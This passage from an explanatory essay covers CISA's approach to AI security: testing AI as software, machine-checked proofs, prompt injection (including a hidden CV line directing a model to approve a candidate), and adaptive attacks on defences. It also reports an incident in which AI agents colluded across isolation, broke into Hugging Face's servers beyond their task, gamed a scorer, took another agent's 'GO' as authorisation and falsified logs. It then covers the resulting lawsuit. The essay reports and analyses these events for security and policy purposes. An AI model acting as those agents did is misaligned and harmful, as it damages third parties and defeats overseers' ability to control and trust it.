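The government has since added another channel, Gold Eagle, which the law firm Wiley describes in its alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CISA runs this clearinghouse with the Treasury and the Department of War. It handles flaws that AI finds in any software, whereas the playbook covers flaws in AI systems.

### Spring and Bawa: test AI as software

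The fullest argument from Einstein's office came in a post by Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic adviser. Spring, a co-author of the 2023 post, had since become Einstein's deputy as deputy chief AI officer. The new post had appeared by 27 November 2024, when Cyble's *CISA Enhances Secure by Design Strategy with AI Red Teaming* (2024) covered it.

In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa discuss testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the established process for checking that software is fit for its purpose, which they trace back more than four decades. Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as safety and security evaluation by a third party, and place it inside TEVV for AI, which belongs inside TEVV for software. They want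 to stop organisations from setting up a second testing process beside the one they already have. To make the case, they argue that software has always had three features that people regard as peculiar to AI.

Software has been able to kill people for decades, which undercuts the claim that AI testing is special because it must deal with physical harm as well as security. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error that occurs when a program's operations happen in an unexpected order. Such errors may appear only with particular timing, so engineers struggle to reproduce them or find the faulty code.

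On reliability, testers worry that an AI system will fail in situations unlike those its developers prepared for. Spring and Bawa answer that the software in a car's automatic brakes must also cope with slippery roads, sudden pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely. The software's designers estimate how likely such events are, choose a safety margin and test whether the real system behaves as they assumed.

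Finally, Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software is "inherently unpredictable", as AI is. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change to its settings or training data can alter its output completely. In ordinary software, researchers disclosed a flaw in 2021 in NGINX, a popular web server, that could give an attacker total control of the machine through a change of one or a few bytes in incoming data. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never producing a certain output.

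The examples show that software could be unsafe and unpredictable before AI arrived, but not that the methods for testing software are enough for AI. "Unpredictable" has several meanings here. The NGINX server was sensitive to tiny changes, but the same bytes would typically trigger the same fault. Rice's theorem concerns what a general procedure can decide, and it applies even to programs that involve no chance. A language model that picks its words partly at random is unpredictable in a third way, more like a race condition.

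The difference affects how much testers can learn from a test. Suppose a chatbot reveals private data in 3 of every 1,000 attempts at a certain attack. A tester who tries the attack 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no failure (0.997^100 ≈ 0.74), and needs about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software engineers know how to do this calculation, so to that extent Spring and Bawa are right that old methods carry over. But an attacker can use a different wording, and 1,000 attempts with one wording reveal little about the next.

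Repair is a bigger problem. Once engineers understood the NGINX flaw, they could correct the code and confirm that the bytes no longer worked. Retraining a chatbot may make the leak rarer without removing it, and may change the chatbot's behaviour elsewhere, so developers need to repeat the earlier tests. The brakes example also depends on engineers being able to state what a brake should do. Nobody has a complete specification for a general-purpose chatbot, so there is much less to verify it against.

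CISA had run into the same trouble in its pilot a few months earlier, when it found some AI tools unpredictable and hard to troubleshoot. Spring could fairly answer that race conditions are hard to troubleshoot too. But the Therac-25 case counts against the view that existing methods are enough. As he and Bawa mention, the Food and Drug Administration has since updated its approval process for medical devices. It kept the general idea of testing a device before sale but changed how it did the testing.

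Spring and Bawa allow for something like this. They accept that tools and technical details will differ, and claim only that AI and software testing are alike in strategy and operations. This limited claim is plausible and useful. A hospital that already tests its software before use should put a chatbot through the same process, with repeated trials added, instead of leaving it to a separate team with its own rules. CISA was following the advice itself. Partners had begun to ask it for penetration tests of language models, in which testers try to break in, and its existing security services covered AI systems.

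### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Einstein's doubt that a tool could fix software assurance has held up less well than her other remarks. Within a year, her former director, Easterly, took the opposite view, saying in October 2025 that AI might end cybersecurity as it exists today (Friedman, 2025, *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security*).

Stronger evidence came a year later. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. Such a proof covers every case within its stated limits, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tries. For one library, which programmers use to build software for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that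 single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. In some libraries, Claude first had to patch bugs that would have made the property false.

Proofs like these used to be too expensive for almost all software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. If a model can do comparable work across many libraries, cost is no longer a good reason for makers to ship code with whole classes of flaws. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, because Rice's theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program.

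The proofs also weaken the link between Einstein's two observations about code. She was right that models learn from careless programmers, but a proof checker is a separate program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. If the checker is sound, it will reject a faulty proof even from a model trained on careless programmers' code. Developers can therefore use code from an author they don't trust, as long as they ask for the proof. The programmers in the 2025 studies' scenarios would have received only the code.

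Much of her caution still applies, because a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. A program can be free of memory errors and still show one patient another patient's records if nobody specified who may see what. The RISC-V proof does not cover multithreaded programs, where race conditions like the one in the Therac-25 arise. Software owners still have to install the patched version, keep passwords safe and repeat the proof when the code changes. The 123 libraries are also ordinary code, whereas to prove that a chatbot will never leak a secret, engineers would need an exact definition of a leak and a way to reason about billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote.

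## After her resignation: prompt injection, AI agents and voluntary commitments

Einstein resigned from CISA in February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass layoffs. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025), she was a probationary employee, but a person familiar with the matter said she left of her own accord and declined the deferred resignation offered to staff. CISA had been about to hire around five more people for her AI team, but the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze prevented this. President Trump had already rescinded the executive order that required agencies to have chief AI officers. CISA said experts across the agency were still working on AI.

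Some of the strongest evidence against treating AI as ordinary software has appeared since she resigned. It concerns attacks on AI systems and attacks by them.

### A flaw without a patch

SQL injection has a reliable fix. The flaw arises when a program pastes what someone types, such as a surname, into a database command, so the database can't distinguish it from the programmer's own words. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command. A company that does this everywhere removes the whole class of flaw, as CISA asks software makers to do.

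In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous, despite their apparent similarity. In his example, a recruiter asks a language model to score a candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The model receives the request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It has no separate channel for commands, so developers have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

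Developers can mark which text is data, scan for suspicious phrases, or train a model to prioritize its instructions. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. Scanning is especially weak because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Tests of published defences support him. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For most of the 12, the developers had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Newer models may resist better, but a good score against last year's attacks is poor evidence that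 a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

This weakens the claim that AI developers can adopt all the usual practices of software security. A developer can still give a prompt injection flaw a CVE identifier and warn customers about it, as the Guidelines recommend, but can't promise a patch that eliminates it.

Developers can still limit what a misled model is able to do. David C recommends ordinary, predictable controls outside the model. He repeats a rule from a discussion between two developers that when a model reads someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the hospital chatbot that opened a stranger's referral letter would have had no more access to patients' calendars than the stranger had. He also advises developers to log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

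Such designs limit what an agent can do. David C points to CaMeL, a system built by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, a second model without access to tools reads the untrusted text, and ordinary code controls where the resulting data may go. On a set of test tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a bank or a hospital, but products that appeal to users mainly because they act freely on incoming messages might lose more.

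Limiting permissions also does little for the recruiter. The model that scores CVs needs no access to anything else, and the harm is the false score. A person could check every CV, but that would remove much of the reason for using the model. David C accepts that the remaining risk is too high for some systems, which may be poor uses for a language model.

His history of SQL injection is still close to Einstein's remark that AI echoes earlier security problems. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most applications. Einstein's comparison therefore fits the way companies neglect a known danger, but it fits the remedy much less well.

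### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many were stuck on accidentally impossible tasks and tried to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it.

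The agents had worked out how to produce the required proof without solving the task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of what the agents did had improved their scores.

The breach caused limited damage. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

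Much of this was an ordinary security failure. The agents communicated through a shared service for installing software packages, which its makers had not designed to keep users apart. They used passwords and keys left exposed on the internet, and previously unknown flaws in both companies' systems. An OpenAI team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the run continued, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations within days, before the people leading the response understood what the agents had been doing.

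OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers. It later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings support the case for ordinary precautions, but they come from the company under scrutiny. A monitor that engineers have improved since an incident may also be better at detecting that incident than the next one.

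The security account leaves out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. No outsider had hacked OpenAI or told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined quickly. Some agents refused, so joining was not inevitable, even for agents with the same opportunity.

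OpenAI traced part of this conduct to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. During that run, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded them for it. Fixing the package service doesn't correct what the model learned, so the company's remedies include stricter isolation and training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible.

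One episode combined both kinds of weakness. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. It accepted an instruction from a source with no authority to give one, as a model does when it obeys a line hidden in a CV. A permission system outside the model could have blocked the action regardless of how the agent interpreted the message.

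The incident also weakened a common safeguard, the logging of an AI system's actions, which the CISA–NCSC Guidelines recommend to providers. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The falsifications the researchers found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. Even so, engineers can't rely on a log that the monitored system can alter.

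METR's account doesn't show how much OpenAI's controls were to blame, because the agreed scope excluded how well the company's safeguards worked. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

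CISA's framing barely addresses this kind of failure. Secure by Design asks makers to protect customers from outsiders who attack a product, but here the product was the attacker and the victim was another company. The Guidelines come closer, since they tell developers to consider what happens if an AI component behaves unexpectedly and to restrict its actions. Spring and Bawa's comparison with automatic brakes helps less, because engineers who test brakes on wet roads don't face an opponent that searches for gaps in the test and shares them with others.

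Even so, the model's conduct need not reduce the company's responsibility. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, said that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people built the test environments, issued the credentials and set the objectives (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). This argument defends CISA's position better than the claim that AI fails just as other software does. A developer can be responsible for an agent it chose to run, even if nobody can fully explain or correct what the agent learned.

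### What the pledge could and could not do

CISA mainly tried to get companies to accept responsibility voluntarily through its Secure by Design pledge, which 68 software companies had signed by its launch in May 2024. They agreed to work towards seven goals within a year. They would increase the use of multi-factor authentication, reduce default passwords, cut at least one whole class of flaw, and get more customers to install patches. They would also publish a policy for outsiders who report flaws, keep accurate CVE records, and help customers find evidence of intrusions.

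The goals were practical, but companies chose how to show their progress. One could report how many more customers used multi-factor authentication while another described a new feature, so buyers had no common measure. None of the goals was specific to AI. The pledge dealt with products sold to businesses, not experiments inside the maker's own network, so a company could have met all seven goals and still run agents in a poorly isolated test.

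House members discussed the pledge at a hearing in December 2024, but it remained voluntary. Easterly left CISA in January 2025, when the administration changed, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the campaign's leaders, announced their departures that April. CISA had relied on persuading companies, so losing the people who did that work mattered more than it would have at an agency that could impose fines.

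OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows the value and limits of voluntary action. It paused some training at significant cost, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. These were serious steps, but the company took them after its agents had harmed someone else. Before the incident, it had put its strongest protections on customer products and fewer on internal evaluations. A company that thinks mainly about its customers' security could easily make the same choice.

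### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

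The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, the company fell well short of the "radical transparency" that CISA asks of software makers.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including detailed reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general.

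The reply has some support, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that any of the companies took enough care. The warning signs from May and June are more relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them should have triggered an earlier response. It maintains that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, and a court may have to decide whether that excuses the company or counts against it.

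Bonta relies on two older areas of law, neither written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a company's public promises about safety can be used as evidence against it. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. It could therefore cover harm to people who never bought anything from OpenAI, while CISA's principle concerns only customers' security outcomes.

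The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts could count violations differently, for example one per misleading statement, but the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

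Criminal law fits these cases less well. Johnson explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no human asked an agent to hack anything. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' attacks.

At the December hearing, Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said companies couldn't call their models "too strong or unpredictable to control" while leaving gaps in their own systems. Members of both parties have published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would require AI companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted first to find out where existing laws fall short, and worried that a rule could take two or three years to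 write and be out of date by then. Chilson also preferred existing law, but said it could require companies to take reasonable care. The dispute was mostly about whether Congress needs new rules to hold developers responsible, which CISA's campaign had tried to do through voluntary commitments.

### CISA's place in AI policy

CISA now has a smaller part in these decisions. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible role in the project, although working with those operators is one of its main duties. Experts later told Geller that the group could struggle to work with them without the agency.

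The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. One of the study's three subjects is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and another is "model control and accountability", which covers many of the issues the Hugging Face incident raised.

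CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. The agency has since begun to rebuild. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that by late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance, and that the agency planned at least 600 further hires. CISA also still does practical AI work, including taking part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and using Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in federal code.

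Some people want CISA to do more. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposed adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as the lead agency, which would give AI companies access to more federal help. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, wants CISA to help federal agencies find flaws, install patches and make informed technology purchases. Easterly had seen the government's purchasing power as a way to press software makers, and it is one of the few ways to do so that don't require new rules for private companies.

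The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Trump's nominee, Mike LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir and faces opposition from senators in both parties. At his hearing on 19 November, he promised to identify the gaps that the cuts had left (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He described CISA as the 911 of cybersecurity, while Secure by Design had aimed to reduce the need for such emergency help.
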